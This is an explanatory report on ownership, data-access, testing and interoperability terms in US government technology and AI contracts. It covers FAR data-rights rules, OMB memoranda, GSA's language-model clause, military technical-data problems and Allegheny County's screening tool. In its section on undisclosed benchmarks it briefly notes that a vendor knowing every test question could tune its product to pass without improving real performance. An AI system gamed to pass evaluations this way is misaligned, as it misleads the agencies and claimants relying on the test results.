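# Ownership, data access and interoperability terms in government technology contracts

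## What a government gets when it buys a technology system

A government technology contract is an agreement under which a public agency pays a company for software, data services or artificial intelligence (AI). The company is called the vendor, whether it built the system or resells another company's. Besides price and delivery dates, the contract sets out who owns the data and the custom parts, what the agency may inspect and test, and how the agency can leave the contract. Data rights are the contract's rules on what the government may do with the data, documents and software connected with the purchase.

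The fullest set of rules and cases comes from the US federal government. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, writes the purchasing policy that agencies must follow. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies can order from, and in autumn 2026 it adopted its own clause for language models. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress.

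Federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). GAO reviewed 13 AI purchases and the 44 contracts and agreements used to make them. Most of the contracts were for services rather than products, meaning that the vendor provides the capability and the agency receives results. GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety, so the proportion may not hold across the government. An agency that buys a service may have no copy of anything when the contract ends, unless the contract gave it one.

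### The layers of a system

Suppose a federal agency that pays unemployment benefits buys a system that gives every new claim a risk score from 0 to 100. An investigator checks claims that score above 80 for fraud before the agency pays them. The federal buyer is hypothetical, because in the United States the states run unemployment insurance and buy under their own rules.

The agency can own any part of this system, hold a licence to it, or have access to it. If it owns the part, it can use, copy, change or share it, and can stop others from doing so. If it holds a licence, it can use a part that belongs to someone else, for the purposes and period specified in the licence. If it has access, it can see or query the part, perhaps only on the vendor's computers and only while the contract runs. Agencies have one of these without the others more often than one would expect.

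**Input data** are the claim forms, wage records and bank details. The agency collected them, so its ownership is rarely in doubt. The vendor needs a licence from the agency to process the records, and the contract has to state whether that licence also lets the vendor use them to train products for other customers. If the vendor cleans and merges the records in its own database, the agency may own every record but lack the access it needs to export the merged file.

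**Outputs and logs** are the scores and the record of which model version produced each one, when, and from what inputs. Together with the inputs, they make up the government data. An agency that owns its scores can send them to a prosecutor or publish statistics on them. A narrow licence may limit them to internal use, and access alone may mean only a screen that shows the current month's scores. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had a licensing problem with a tool that assessed storm damage from aerial images. Officials told GAO that they could not share the tool's outputs with federal and state partners because they had not obtained certain data rights when they awarded the contract.

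**Outcomes** are what the investigators found: fraud, an honest mistake, or nothing wrong. They normally sit in the agency's own case files, and the agency owns them. People drafting a contract can easily forget them because the vendor may never handle them, but without them nobody can tell whether a high score is related to fraud. The vendor may well ask for a licence to use them, since scoring models are trained on them. Access becomes difficult if a second vendor runs the case files and charges for extracts.

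**Interfaces** are the connections and file formats through which the claims system sends records and receives scores. The agency needs a licence to use the interface and its documentation and to let other companies' software connect to it, but ownership matters little. With access alone, the agency depends on the vendor to make each new connection. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, by OMB's director, Vought (2025), defines interoperability as the ability of systems to exchange information and use what they have exchanged. Portability is the ability to move data and custom work to another system in usable form. An agency without either gradually becomes locked in, meaning that it depends on a vendor because leaving would cost too much or take too long.

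**Custom work**, or custom development, is anything the vendor makes specifically for the agency, such as code that reads the wage database, rules for seasonal workers, or a version of the model trained on the agency's old claims. An agency that owns this work can give it to the next vendor. An agency that licenses it may be able to run it only alongside the first vendor's product. An agency that has only bought access loses it when the subscription ends.

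**The underlying model** is the general scoring engine that the vendor sells to many customers. The agency will almost never own it. A licence might let the agency run a copy on its own machines. If the agency buys access instead, it sends claims to the vendor's servers and gets scores back, and the vendor can change the model from one month to the next. Even without owning any of the model, the agency can negotiate a testing right, which would let it run its own evaluations on the system.

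Some of these layers deserve more effort than others. Some officials who run the more established federal programmes told GAO that the government should prioritise owning data over acquiring algorithms.

### The default rules in the United States

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs most federal purchases. Its rules on data rights, in *Subpart 27.4*, apply to civilian agencies (the Defense Department has its own) and define "data" broadly enough to include software. What the government may do with a piece of data depends mainly on who paid to develop it.

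The government gets broad rights in the work it pays for. *52.227-14 Rights in Data-General* (2014), the standard FAR clause, gives it unlimited rights in data first produced in performing the contract. It may use, change, disclose and distribute that data for any purpose, and let others do the same. If the vendor wrote the rules for seasonal workers under the contract, the agency could give those rules to a competitor.

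By contrast, the vendor may withhold software that it developed with its own money and instead supply a description of its functions and performance, without source code or algorithms. If the contract does require delivery, the government normally gets restricted rights. It can run the software on the computers for which it was bought, keep backups and adapt it, but cannot pass it to outsiders other than its own support contractors. Limited rights similarly protect privately funded data other than software, such as trade secrets in technical documents. If both sides paid and their contributions can't be separated, *Subpart 27.4* lets the agency accept less than unlimited rights, and suggests this when the vendor bears about half the cost.

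An agency with unlimited rights in data still does not own it. The vendor can use, release and publish any data that it first produced or specifically used in the work, unless the law, the contract or a restrictive marking on the data prevents it. So if the contract does not address reuse, the vendor can usually reuse the data. To get title, the agency has to negotiate for it, for instance through an assignment of copyright.

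It can also be unclear whether work is old or new. The vendor's protection extends to "minor modifications" of its privately funded software, but the clause does not define "minor". A vendor could argue that a model retrained on the agency's old claims is its own product with a small change, and the agency could argue that it is new work. A careful contract states in advance whether the retrained model counts as a minor modification or new work.

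Buyers can easily confuse having rights in data with receiving it. A data-rights clause sets out what each side may do with data but not which data the vendor must deliver, so *Subpart 27.4* requires the contract to list them. An agency could hold unlimited rights in scoring logs even though no term requires the vendor to deliver them.

For commercial software, meaning software on sale to the general public, agencies instead accept the vendor's customary public licence, as long as it is consistent with federal law and meets the government's needs. Under this rule, FAR's *12.212 Computer software*, the vendor generally does not have to supply technical information that other customers do not get, and the government has only the rights that the licence specifies. The Defense Department's rule, *227.7202-1 Policy*, also starts from the customary licence. The reasoning is that the vendor built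 the product at its own risk for many buyers, and that good companies will avoid government work if it means giving up their trade secrets.

If the scoring engine is a commercial product, the agency starts with the vendor's standard licence, which may give it neither logs nor a right to test, though it can negotiate for more. *Subpart 27.4* warns contracting officers, the officials who sign for the government, to be cautious with vendors' standard terms because companies write them for commercial sales. More purchases now start from this position because, as GAO notes, executive orders of spring 2025 told agencies to buy commercial products and services wherever practicable.

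These rules are being rewritten. OMB (2026) announced the first of three batches of proposed changes to the FAR in June. The second batch, of 18 September, covers both commercial purchasing and data rights. It came with a 30-day comment period and no date for final rules, according to the law firm Wiley (2026) in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. In the meantime, nearly all agencies work from temporary replacement texts. Koses (2025) put GSA's version into force on 3 November 2025 in *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 27*. It keeps the standard data-rights clause word for word but deletes an optional clause that gave the government minimum rights in commercial software. Koses cautions that contracting officers may have to cover such matters separately. Another law firm, PilieroMazza, notes that contracts for works such as films and reports must now also spell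 out the government's rights themselves.

### When the agency has to secure each right

GAO divides a federal purchase into the periods before, at and after award. Vought's memorandum divides it into finer stages. The memorandum covers AI contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025, but excludes national security systems and common products, such as word processors, that merely contain some AI.

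The agency first works out what it needs the system to do and what it will need to see. Vought directs it to involve people from data, privacy, legal and other offices. The agency also makes an initial judgement on whether the use is "high-impact", a category for AI that is the main basis for decisions with significant effects on people, such as their access to government services. A score that decides whose benefits are delayed would probably qualify. Officials on Maven, a defence programme that picks out potential targets in imagery, told GAO that the Defense Department funded it without clear requirements to move fast, which left the programme unable to hold vendors to their weekly deliverables.

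In the solicitation, the document that invites bids, the agency tells vendors which rights it wants so that they can price them and compete on them. The solicitation should cover portability, licensing terms, pricing, the use of government data and, for high-impact systems, the documentation the vendor must provide.

At award, the agency compares the bids, tests the systems as far as practicable, and signs the contract. Vought's long list of terms for that contract includes a permanent ban on using the agency's non-public inputs and outputs to train commercial AI without its explicit consent, and the ability to evaluate the system regularly on test data the vendor cannot see. Award is also the last point at which the agency can turn to rival bidders. To meet a deadline, FEMA ordered a second system, which helped communities draft disaster plans, through an existing contract. This limited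 the AI terms FEMA could add, and it then could not require the vendor to test the system after award.

During performance, the agency uses its rights to run tests, read the logs, and check new versions before they go live. If it forgot to include a right in the contract, adding it generally requires the vendor's agreement and probably more money. But if the contract includes certain optional FAR clauses, the agency can order additional data, or inspect withheld data at the vendor's premises, for up to three years after it accepts the last deliverable.

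According to Vought, closeout begins as soon as the agency decides not to extend the contract. The agency and the vendor agree on file formats, when access expires and a plan for the transfer. They do this under terms in the original contract, so an agency whose contract lacks those terms has little to rely on.

| Right | Put it in writing by | Use it during |
|---|---|---|
| Control of government data, and the ban on training with it | Solicitation, then award | Performance and after |
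| Delivery of logs, in a named format | Requirements, then award | Performance and closeout |
| Tests before purchase | Solicitation | Award |
| Tests and monitoring in use | Award | Performance |
| Use of interfaces by other vendors' software | Award | Performance |
| Rights in custom work | Award | Closeout and the next competition |
| Access after the contract ends | Award | Closeout |

### Prime contractors and subcontractors

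The company that signs with the government is the prime contractor, and the companies it hires are subcontractors. For the risk score, the prime contractor might be a consulting firm that gets the scoring engine from a software company, which rents servers from a cloud company. The agency has a contract only with the consulting firm. If that contract requires logs but the software company never agreed to produce them, the agency has a claim against the consulting firm but doesn't get the logs.

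The remedy is to pass the prime contractor's obligations on to its subcontractors, which procurement lawyers call flow-down. Under the standard FAR clause, the prime must obtain from its subcontractors all the data and rights it needs to meet its obligations to the government. If a subcontractor refuses, the prime must report this promptly and cannot proceed with the subcontract until the contracting officer authorises it in writing. However, flow-down passes on only what the prime itself owes, and *Subpart 27.4* does not prescribe the clause for purchases of commercial software, so the agency has to write the obligation into those contracts.

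### Bias, data skew and slant

Much of the argument over testing rights concerns three faults that an agency might want to look for.

Bias is a systematic difference in errors or outcomes between groups of people. For example, the system is biased if it flags 12 in every 100 honest claimants who speak little English but 4 in every 100 other honest claimants. People disagree, though, about which measure of fairness should count.

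Data skew is a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it processes in use. FEMA officials expected their damage-assessment tool to be less accurate on images from regions unlike those in its training images. They told GAO they had not documented the feedback they gave the vendor on the tool's accuracy, so colleagues elsewhere on the same contract might have had no warning.

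A system has a slant when its answers systematically favour a viewpoint, a company or another interest. An example is a chatbot that keeps recommending its maker's products when staff ask it to compare suppliers.

Skew can cause bias if the unfamiliar cases come mostly from one group, but it can also make a system equally worse for everyone. Bias can also occur without skew. A model that learned from investigators who always looked hardest at one group will repeat that pattern even on familiar data.

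### Four views of what to demand

People who write about these contracts disagree on which terms a government should bargain hardest for. Some argue that it should own the data, code and custom models that public money paid for. Others think ownership matters less than an enforceable right to test and monitor the system. Defenders of ordinary commercial terms reply that special demands raise prices and drive vendors away, so agencies should buy much as other customers do. A fourth group says any of these terms will fail if the agency lacks staff who can write and enforce them, so agencies should build those skills first.

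## The case for public ownership of data, code and custom models

People who want governments to own their software argue first that it contains policy choices. In the unemployment example, somebody decided that a score above 80 sends a claim to an investigator. A cut-off of 70 would catch more fraud but also delay more honest claimants. Somebody also chose the past cases used to train the model. If officials had put such choices in a regulation, they would normally have had to publish a draft, take comments and give reasons. When the choices are built into a vendor's product, the agency may receive them as default settings.

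The argument for ownership builds on that observation:

1. A system that decides how the government treats people makes policy.
2. Officials and the public must be able to inspect policy and change it.
3. After the vendor leaves, the government can do both only if it owns the system.

Different writers supply different parts of this, and few of them defend all of it.

### Software as policy

Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger, of the University of California, Berkeley, argue in *Procurement as Policy* (2019) that agencies buy machine-learning systems much as they buy other equipment. This leaves policy choices to the vendor's engineers, who decide what the system should aim for, which errors are tolerable and how much discretion front-line staff keep. The public has no chance to comment, and the agency keeps no record of the reasons. US courts can strike down agency decisions that are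 "arbitrary and capricious", which generally means the agency cannot give a reasoned explanation for them. Mulligan and Bamberger think an agency fails this test if it adopts a vendor's design choices without deliberating about them.

Their remedy is mostly procedural. They want agencies to bring in expertise, involve the public when a design choice sets policy, and prefer systems whose workings staff can question. An agency could do much of this with a licensed system, as long as the vendor disclosed enough.

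Bamberger also co-signed *Provisioning Digital Tools and Systems for Government Use* (Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Georgetown University researchers on why agencies buy so much. According to the paper, GSA has worked since 1979 under laws that direct it to get what it needs from private suppliers. OMB guidance lets agencies develop their own products only for an "inherently governmental function". Cohen and colleagues accept this approach for office furniture and personal computers. For systems designed around a government task, they think it helps produce tools that lock agencies in and are opaque to policymakers and the public. They recommend rethinking the choice between making and buying, and requiring interoperability and transparency either way. They acknowledge that operating costs and legal obstacles were not their main concern at this stage, so the paper does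 not show that ownership is worth the cost.

### Control after the vendor leaves

A benefits system needs changes for as long as the benefit exists. Suppose the legislature raises the earnings limit from January. If only the vendor is allowed to change the code, it has considerable influence over when the law takes effect and how much it costs to carry out. Or suppose a court asks, two years after the contract ended, why the agency refused a claim. The agency may be unable to find out if it doesn't have the old code and model.

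18F, a software consultancy inside GSA that worked for other agencies until GSA closed it in 2025, gave buying advice based on these worries. *De-risking Custom Technology Projects*, by 18F staff Carnahan, Hart and Jaquith, was written for officials who fund and oversee large software projects, and one of its stated aims was "to return control to government". A related 18F checklist covers whether the request for bids requires regular delivery of working code, documentation and testing, with "ownership of all work products remaining with the state". Regular delivery matters as much as ownership because it lets an agency check every few weeks that the code runs. Otherwise, the agency may find at closeout that it owns files no other company can turn into a working system.

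18F was happy for governments to buy commercial software for tasks such as word processing, but it told officials to be extremely wary of vendors who promised that a commercial product would handle a specialised, critical task straight out of the box. An agency can end up paying for so much customisation that it effectively has custom software it does not own. 18F's *De-risking Government Technology Guide* (2024) therefore treats customised commercial software as a separate option from commercial and custom software. The guide also covers "product ownership", which in software teams means that one person, here a government employee, decides what the team builds next. An agency can lack this control even if it holds the copyright.

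A federal regulation, 45 CFR 95.617, already requires states to own software that vendors design or install with federal money for Medicaid and several other benefit programmes. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare and pays much of the cost of states' Medicaid systems, says in its training material that "states should own and have access to the software they have paid for". The regulation exempts packages that vendors sell to the general public at catalogue prices, so it does not cover much of what states now buy.

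The third premise is too strong as worded. An agency with unlimited rights under the standard FAR clause and a working copy of the code does not hold title, but it can already inspect the code, change it and pass it on. Title would also let the agency stop the vendor from using the work, which matters a good deal if a model was trained on confidential claims but does little for inspection or repair. The argument supports giving the agency a permanent copy, with the right to modify it and share it with the next vendor. Ownership is the simplest way to secure those terms, but not the only one.

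### What the GSA clause lets the government own

GSA is trying to write ownership terms into federal AI contracts through its clause for language models, GSAR 552.239-7001. It wrote two drafts and a final version in 2026. Burr & Forman (2026), in *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, called the first draft the most comprehensive attempt so far to define contractors' obligations when they use AI on a federal contract.

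Suppose a benefits agency buys a language model to draft replies to claimants' letters. The vendor writes a system prompt, a standing set of instructions for the model, and loads the benefit rules into a store that the model searches before answering. The vendor also fine-tunes the model on 20,000 old letters. This further training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds.

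GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government ownership of nearly all of this. Government data covered everything staff put into the system and everything that came out, including prompts, documents, logs and synthetic data. "Custom development" covered any modification, configuration or enhancement made specifically for the government, and expressly included models changed by fine-tuning. The vendor kept the base model. It could use the government's data and the custom work only to perform and support the contract, and had to reserve the custom model for the government's exclusive use. Any rights the vendor acquired in government data or in works derived from it passed to the government as soon as they arose.

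The March draft let the agency and the vendor agree to revise the intellectual property paragraph in an individual order. Ownership was therefore only a default, which an agency in a hurry could have traded away.

GSA published a heavily revised draft on 17 June. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, describe it as a significant revision, but the central sentence on ownership survived. The government would still own "all Government Data and Custom Developments", as the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) quotes it. The changes protected what the vendor brings to the job. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) picks out three of them:

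- A new category, "Background Data", covered the vendor's pre-existing content that the model might draw on, and the vendor kept ownership of it in its original form.
- The government's licence to use the model shrank from "any lawful Government purpose" to the purposes of the particular contract or order.
- The vendor did not have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets.

Under the June text, the government owned the model's outputs even where they incorporated Background Data. For example, the benefits vendor might sell a library of plain-English paragraphs to many agencies, and the model might copy some of them into its draft letters. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members sell commercial products to the government, complained that the vendor's own material could become government property simply by passing through the model. It also pointed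 out that the definition of Background Data covered only "pre-existing" content. A paragraph that the vendor wrote at its own expense after the award had no clear status.

The final text addresses both complaints. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), Background Data now includes material developed independently of the contract, regardless of when the vendor made it. The definition of outputs excludes underlying Background Data and other companies' proprietary data. So the agency would own the finished letter but gain no claim on the vendor's library.

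The clause took effect on 19 October. GSA issued it as a class deviation, which is effectively policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. None of the main changes from June that Will lists concerns who owns custom developments or what happens to them when the contract ends. An agency that depends on either point should still check its own contract, particularly because individual orders may differ.

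### Owning a model and having it deleted

Owning a fine-tuned model can mean little if the vendor must delete it when the contract ends. Under the March draft's closeout terms, the vendor had to delete all government data and custom developments, along with backups and derivatives, and certify the deletion in writing, unless the government directed otherwise in writing. According to PolicyRisk's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations*, the June draft kept the duty to delete permanently and certify.

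Requiring the vendor to destroy the old letters when the contract ends is sensible, since the agency has its own copies. The fine-tuned model is a harder case. The March draft required tools for exporting chat histories, uploaded documents and custom knowledge bases, but did not list model weights. The June draft said that vendors need not disclose weights. A fully fine-tuned model is an altered copy of the whole base model, so a vendor that handed it over would also hand over most of its own product. The agency could therefore own a model that it has no practical way to receive and that the vendor must destroy on the last day of the contract.

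Some vendors instead leave the base model unchanged when they fine-tune and store the adjustments in a small separate file, often called an adapter. The agency could take the adapter elsewhere, but it would work only with the base model the vendor made it for.

In both cases ownership helps protect confidentiality, because the vendor cannot keep a model trained on claimants' letters for its own use or sell it to anyone else. If the agency also wants to keep using the custom model, it has to require delivery in the order, settle what base model the custom model will run on, and tell the vendor in time not to delete its copy.

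### What the military did not buy

The Defense Department owns its aircraft and vehicles outright, but for decades it has been unable to fully maintain some of them. It has often lacked the technical data, meaning the drawings, specifications, test procedures and manuals that a mechanic or a rival manufacturer needs.

In *Weapons Acquisition* (2006), GAO described seven Army and Air Force programmes, among them the C-17 transport aircraft, the F-22 fighter, the Stryker armoured vehicle and the M4 carbine. The services wanted to change how they maintained the equipment, for instance by moving work into military depots or opening it to competition to save money, but found that they lacked the necessary data rights. Circumstances differed, but GAO found that decisions made during the original purchase were a primary reason in each case. It also warned that data rights can become prohibitively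 expensive if the services put off buying them. Programmes put it off anyway, understandably, because the money for data comes out of this year's budget and the repairs may be fifteen years away.

The F-35 fighter is the most expensive case, with the US fleet expected to cost about $1.3 trillion to operate and maintain over its lifetime. GAO's *F-35 Aircraft* (2023) found that in March 2023 the fleet could fly its missions only about 55% of the time, far below the programme's goals, and that more than 10,000 parts were waiting for repair. GAO listed missing technical data among the causes, along with depots years behind schedule, too few spare parts and inadequate training. These findings don't show how many aircraft would have flown if the military had bought the data.

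Supporters of a "right to repair" want Congress to establish it for all contracts at once. The Warrior Right to Repair Act, which Senators Elizabeth Warren and Tim Sheehy introduced in July 2025, would have required contractors to give the military fair and reasonable access to parts, tools and repair information. The House and Senate versions of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2026 both contained repair provisions, but negotiators removed them from the final text in December 2025. The Army had already received orders in April 2025 to seek repair rights in new and existing contracts. A separate law requires major programmes to use modular designs, so that the military can replace a part without having its internal drawings.

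This history supports the worry about what happens after the original purchase more than it supports full ownership as the remedy. The expensive mistake was failing to order the data at the start. A mechanic needs the manual, the diagnostic software and permission to use them, but not the copyright in the aircraft's design.

### A publicly owned algorithm

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When somebody calls the child-protection hotline to report suspected neglect, the tool searches county records and produces a score from 1 to 20 that reflects how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. Hotline staff see the score before deciding whether to investigate. The county commissioned the tool from an academic team led by Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, owns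 it, and has published descriptions of how it works.

Outside researchers have since learned a lot about the tool, much of it unflattering. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova reported in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that a technical fault had caused the tool to show some wrong scores. Hotline staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues found in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children, compared with 9% in the decisions staff actually made.

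In *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), Gerchick and colleagues, working with the American Civil Liberties Union, examined which county records count towards a family's score and how the developers turned probabilities into the 20 bands. They treated these design choices as value judgements with consequences for families. Mulligan and Bamberger had made a similar point about such systems in general, but Gerchick and colleagues could point to particular choices.

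Public ownership helped because no vendor could refuse access on grounds of trade secrecy. The records are confidential, however, so the county still had to agree to share them with each group of researchers. A county less willing to be criticised could own its algorithm and show it to nobody. A contract with a private vendor could also have allowed the same studies, if the county had asked for this before signing. The case shows that public ownership can make scrutiny easier, but one unusually open county is not much evidence of what other owners would do.

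### The base model and the people to run it

The Allegheny tool is also a fairly simple statistical model, and the county can hold all of it. With most language models, the agency can own the system prompt, the document store and perhaps an adapter, but the vendor keeps the base model. Much of what supporters of public ownership call policy depends on the base model. Its training affects how the benefits assistant interprets an ambiguous letter, when it declines to answer and whose account it tends to favor. Owning the custom parts doesn't let the agency inspect that training or keep the assistant's behavior from changing when the vendor retires a version.

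Models with published weights can make an agency less dependent on a vendor. The agency can keep a copy, have a vendor fine-tune it, and run the result after that vendor has gone. The final GSA clause distinguishes open-weight models, whose weights are public, from fully open ones, whose developers also publish the code and training data. Inspectors need more than the weights to find out what a model was trained on. Will notes that the clause also relaxes some rules on foreign control for fully open models but not for open-weight ones, so this option may be more limited than it appears.

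If the agency has to rely on a closed model, its best investment is probably the material needed to rebuild the custom work: the old letters with corrected replies, the rules in the document store, and a set of test cases. These remain useful when a better base model appears, whereas a fine-tuned version of last year's model may not be worth moving. The programme officials who told GAO to put data ahead of algorithms took a similar view.

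The other objection is that owned code is of little use to an agency without people who can run it. Cohen and colleagues concede that while larger federal agencies are building teams of technologists, smaller ones often cannot, even when their work is critical. Allegheny County had its own analysts and a long relationship with outside academics, which most counties lack.

Defenders of ownership can answer that the agency doesn't need to maintain the code itself. It only needs to be able to hire another company to do so, which it can't do if the original vendor holds the only copy. This is a fair answer for ordinary software, provided the documentation is good enough for a newcomer to work from. But someone in government still has to check the code when it arrives, judge whether the new company's price is reasonable, and notice when the system goes wrong. An agency without staff to do those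 jobs would be paying for an option it is unlikely to use.

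## The case for testing and monitoring rights without ownership

An agency that owns its prompts, document store and old letters still relies on a base model that belongs to someone else. Supporters of testing rights think this is acceptable. The benefits agency needs to know whether the assistant's replies to claimants are correct, and to find out quickly if they stop being correct. It can do both without owning the model.

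The best argument for testing and monitoring rights without ownership is that an owner would have to run the same tests. A language model's weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can yet read them well enough to predict what a benefits agency's assistant will tell a claimant who disputes an overpayment. To find out, the agency has to send the assistant a few hundred letters and check the replies. It learns the same thing from those replies whether it owns the weights or pays for access.

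Tests of the whole system also catch faults outside the model. Suppose the earnings limit went up in January but the document store still holds last year's figure. The assistant would then quote the wrong limit in every letter that mentions it, and someone inspecting only the model would find nothing wrong. A single test letter about part-time earnings would probably expose the error.

Few vendors will sell a leading base model at a price a benefits agency could pay, but they give up much less by letting a customer run tests. OMB accepted this tradeoff in its December 2025 guidance on language models. According to ExecutiveGov, the guidance requires agencies to get enough information to judge a model against federal standards, but advises them not to force vendors to disclose model weights.

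The technology blogger Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends the GSA clause to private companies as a starting point for their own contracts. Zava favours terms that tie a promised right to something the buyer can test. This standard is hard to meet. If the agency can test only a demonstration copy, or learns of a change a month after it happened, its contractual rights may do little for claimants.

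### From M-24-18 to the GSA clause

Under two administrations, OMB has told agencies to bargain for testing and monitoring. In September 2024, under President Biden, it issued memorandum M-24-18 on buying AI, with the strictest terms for systems that affect people's rights or safety. Vought replaced it in April 2025 with M-25-22, which directs agencies to secure regular evaluations on data the vendor cannot see. The new version put more weight on competition and American-made AI but kept the requirement for continued testing.

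Both memoranda left contracting officers to write the terms. An officer who has never bought a language model may not know what to ask for. FEMA's officials could not require a vendor to test its system after award because the contract omitted that requirement. GSA's clause gives officers standard wording.

GSA's first draft, of 6 March 2026, would have required vendors to tell the government about material changes in advance, give it access to successor models and provide summaries of the model's intermediate reasoning steps, according to JD Supra's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI*. After protests from industry, GSA published the second draft on 17 June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) explains that this version still let the government test without warning and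 on undisclosed benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a method for scoring the answers.

GSA released the final text on 28 September in an internal policy memo, RGO-2026-01. It weakens some of the government's monitoring rights. The deadline for reporting harmful changes now starts on the day the vendor identifies the change, and the summaries cover only steps the system records. But the government gained a broader power to suspend use.

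### What kind of rule the clause is

GSA normally amends the GSAR, its supplement to the FAR, through formal rulemaking. A class deviation authorises contracting officers to depart from the published regulation across a whole category of contracts without waiting for that process, whereas an individual deviation covers only one contract. In the April version of the memo, GSA (2026) ordered its purchasing staff to follow the deviation text instead of the published regulation. The July version (GSA, 2026) allows them to use new text immediately. Use of the AI clause became mandatory on 19 October.

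The clause therefore binds GSA's contracting staff now, but it applies only to contracts that GSA's rules govern. The benefits agency gets these terms if it orders through a GSA contract that contains the clause. If it signs its own contract with the same vendor, it has to negotiate for the terms or copy them in.

Many agencies buy software through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of long-running contracts with pre-negotiated terms. GSA updates the schedule through numbered "refreshes". It changes the standard solicitation for new vendors, then issues a mass modification to apply the same changes to existing contracts (Inside Government Contracts, 2025). GSA first planned to include the AI clause in Refresh 31. It held the clause back after industry feedback and also left it out of Refresh 32 on 4 June, according to Federal Schedules' *GSA MAS Refresh 32* (2026).

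GSA then planned to include the clause in Refresh 34 on 6 November, according to Wiley's October alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It is unclear whether GSA kept to that date. An agency ordering from the schedule should check that the vendor's contract includes clause 552.239-7001 before relying on any of the rights below.

### Promises to try, and resold models

Some of the clause's duties require the vendor only to make "reasonable efforts" or "best efforts". A vendor that promises access to a new model breaks the contract if it never provides it, but if the vendor promises only efforts, the agency has to show that it did not try hard enough, which is much easier to dispute. Lawyers generally treat best efforts as the more demanding promise, but US courts often see little difference between the two. Neither promise is likely to make a vendor liable for something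 outside its control.

Many vendors sell a model they did not make. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement complained that the June draft assumed the contractor owned and ran the model, when most contractors do neither. Letson and colleagues noted that the draft would have passed obligations down the whole supply chain, to developers, operators, integrators and service providers. In the final version, the prime contractor has to pass the clause only to subcontractors that handle government data.

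Suppose the benefits agency buys its drafting assistant from an integrator, a company that assembles other companies' products into a working system. If the integrator sends claimants' letters to the model developer's own servers, the developer handles government data, so the clause should flow down to it. If a cloud company hosts the model and the developer never receives the letters, the developer probably owes the government nothing under the clause. The developer still decides how to train the next version and when to retire the current one.

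Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued over the summer, as Will reported, that obligations should fall on whoever handles the data rather than whoever built the model. That principle works well for keeping claimants' letters confidential but less well for monitoring, because the developer usually knows more about a change to the model than anyone who handles the letters. The agency still has a claim against the integrator, which remains responsible for carrying out the clause.

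### Testing the live system

Will quotes the final wording, under which the government "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments of the LLM" (large language model). The assessments can cover bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor the government chooses. They can also cover "unsolicited ideological content", which belongs to a separate argument about slant. According to Zava, the right extends to the system as deployed and configured for its users. The benefits agency can therefore test the assistant as its caseworkers use it, with the agency's own system prompt and document store.

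The agency's right to test is firm, but the vendor has to make only best efforts to provide the tools and interfaces for testing. Without a suitable interface, staff could still paste test letters into the chat window, which they might do once for 400 letters but probably not every Monday. With a programming interface, a script could run the same set overnight. The agency would do well to see this working during a pilot, as Zava suggests, and to specify in the order who pays for the test queries.

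Resale causes less trouble here than elsewhere. Test letters follow the same route as real ones, so an integrator can open its product to testing without much help from the developer. Fixing the faults that testing finds can be harder. The integrator can correct a system prompt or an outdated document, but if the fault lies in the base model, the integrator can only complain to the developer or change models.

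Vendors objected most to secret tests. BSA, a trade association for software companies, asked GSA to use widely available evaluation methods instead of "undisclosed, bespoke government standards". ACT also objected to undisclosed benchmarks in its *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026). The objection has merit, because a vendor can't price or prepare for a standard it has never seen, and an agency could write a bad test. But a vendor that knows every test question can tune its product to pass, perhaps without improving how the product performs outside the test.

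Both sides could get most of what they want. The agency could publish what it measures, how it scores the replies, the pass mark and 20 sample letters, and keep the other 380 secret. After a failed test, it could release a few of the failures to help the vendor diagnose the problem, then replace them with new letters. The vendor's servers will still receive the secret letters each time the agency runs the test, so the ban on training with government data has to cover test letters too.

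### Documentation on request

Documents help an agency decide what to test. If a developer reports that its model is weak at arithmetic, the benefits agency should add test letters that require the assistant to calculate a repayment.

The final clause gives the agency less here than the term's name suggests. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that the duty to supply documentation and testing methods on request is tied to the administration's "unbiased AI principles". According to Wiley's alert, vendors must also provide guidance and documentation where compliance depends on how the agency configures and deploys the model. An agency that wants the developer's test results on legal letters, for example, may not be able to get them under either duty.

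OMB's December 2025 guidance fills part of the gap by requiring agencies to ask for an acceptable use policy, user guides, a way for users to report bad outputs, and a model, system or data card. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* describes such a card as a summary of the training process, known risks and benchmark scores. Agencies can ask for more, including details of training.

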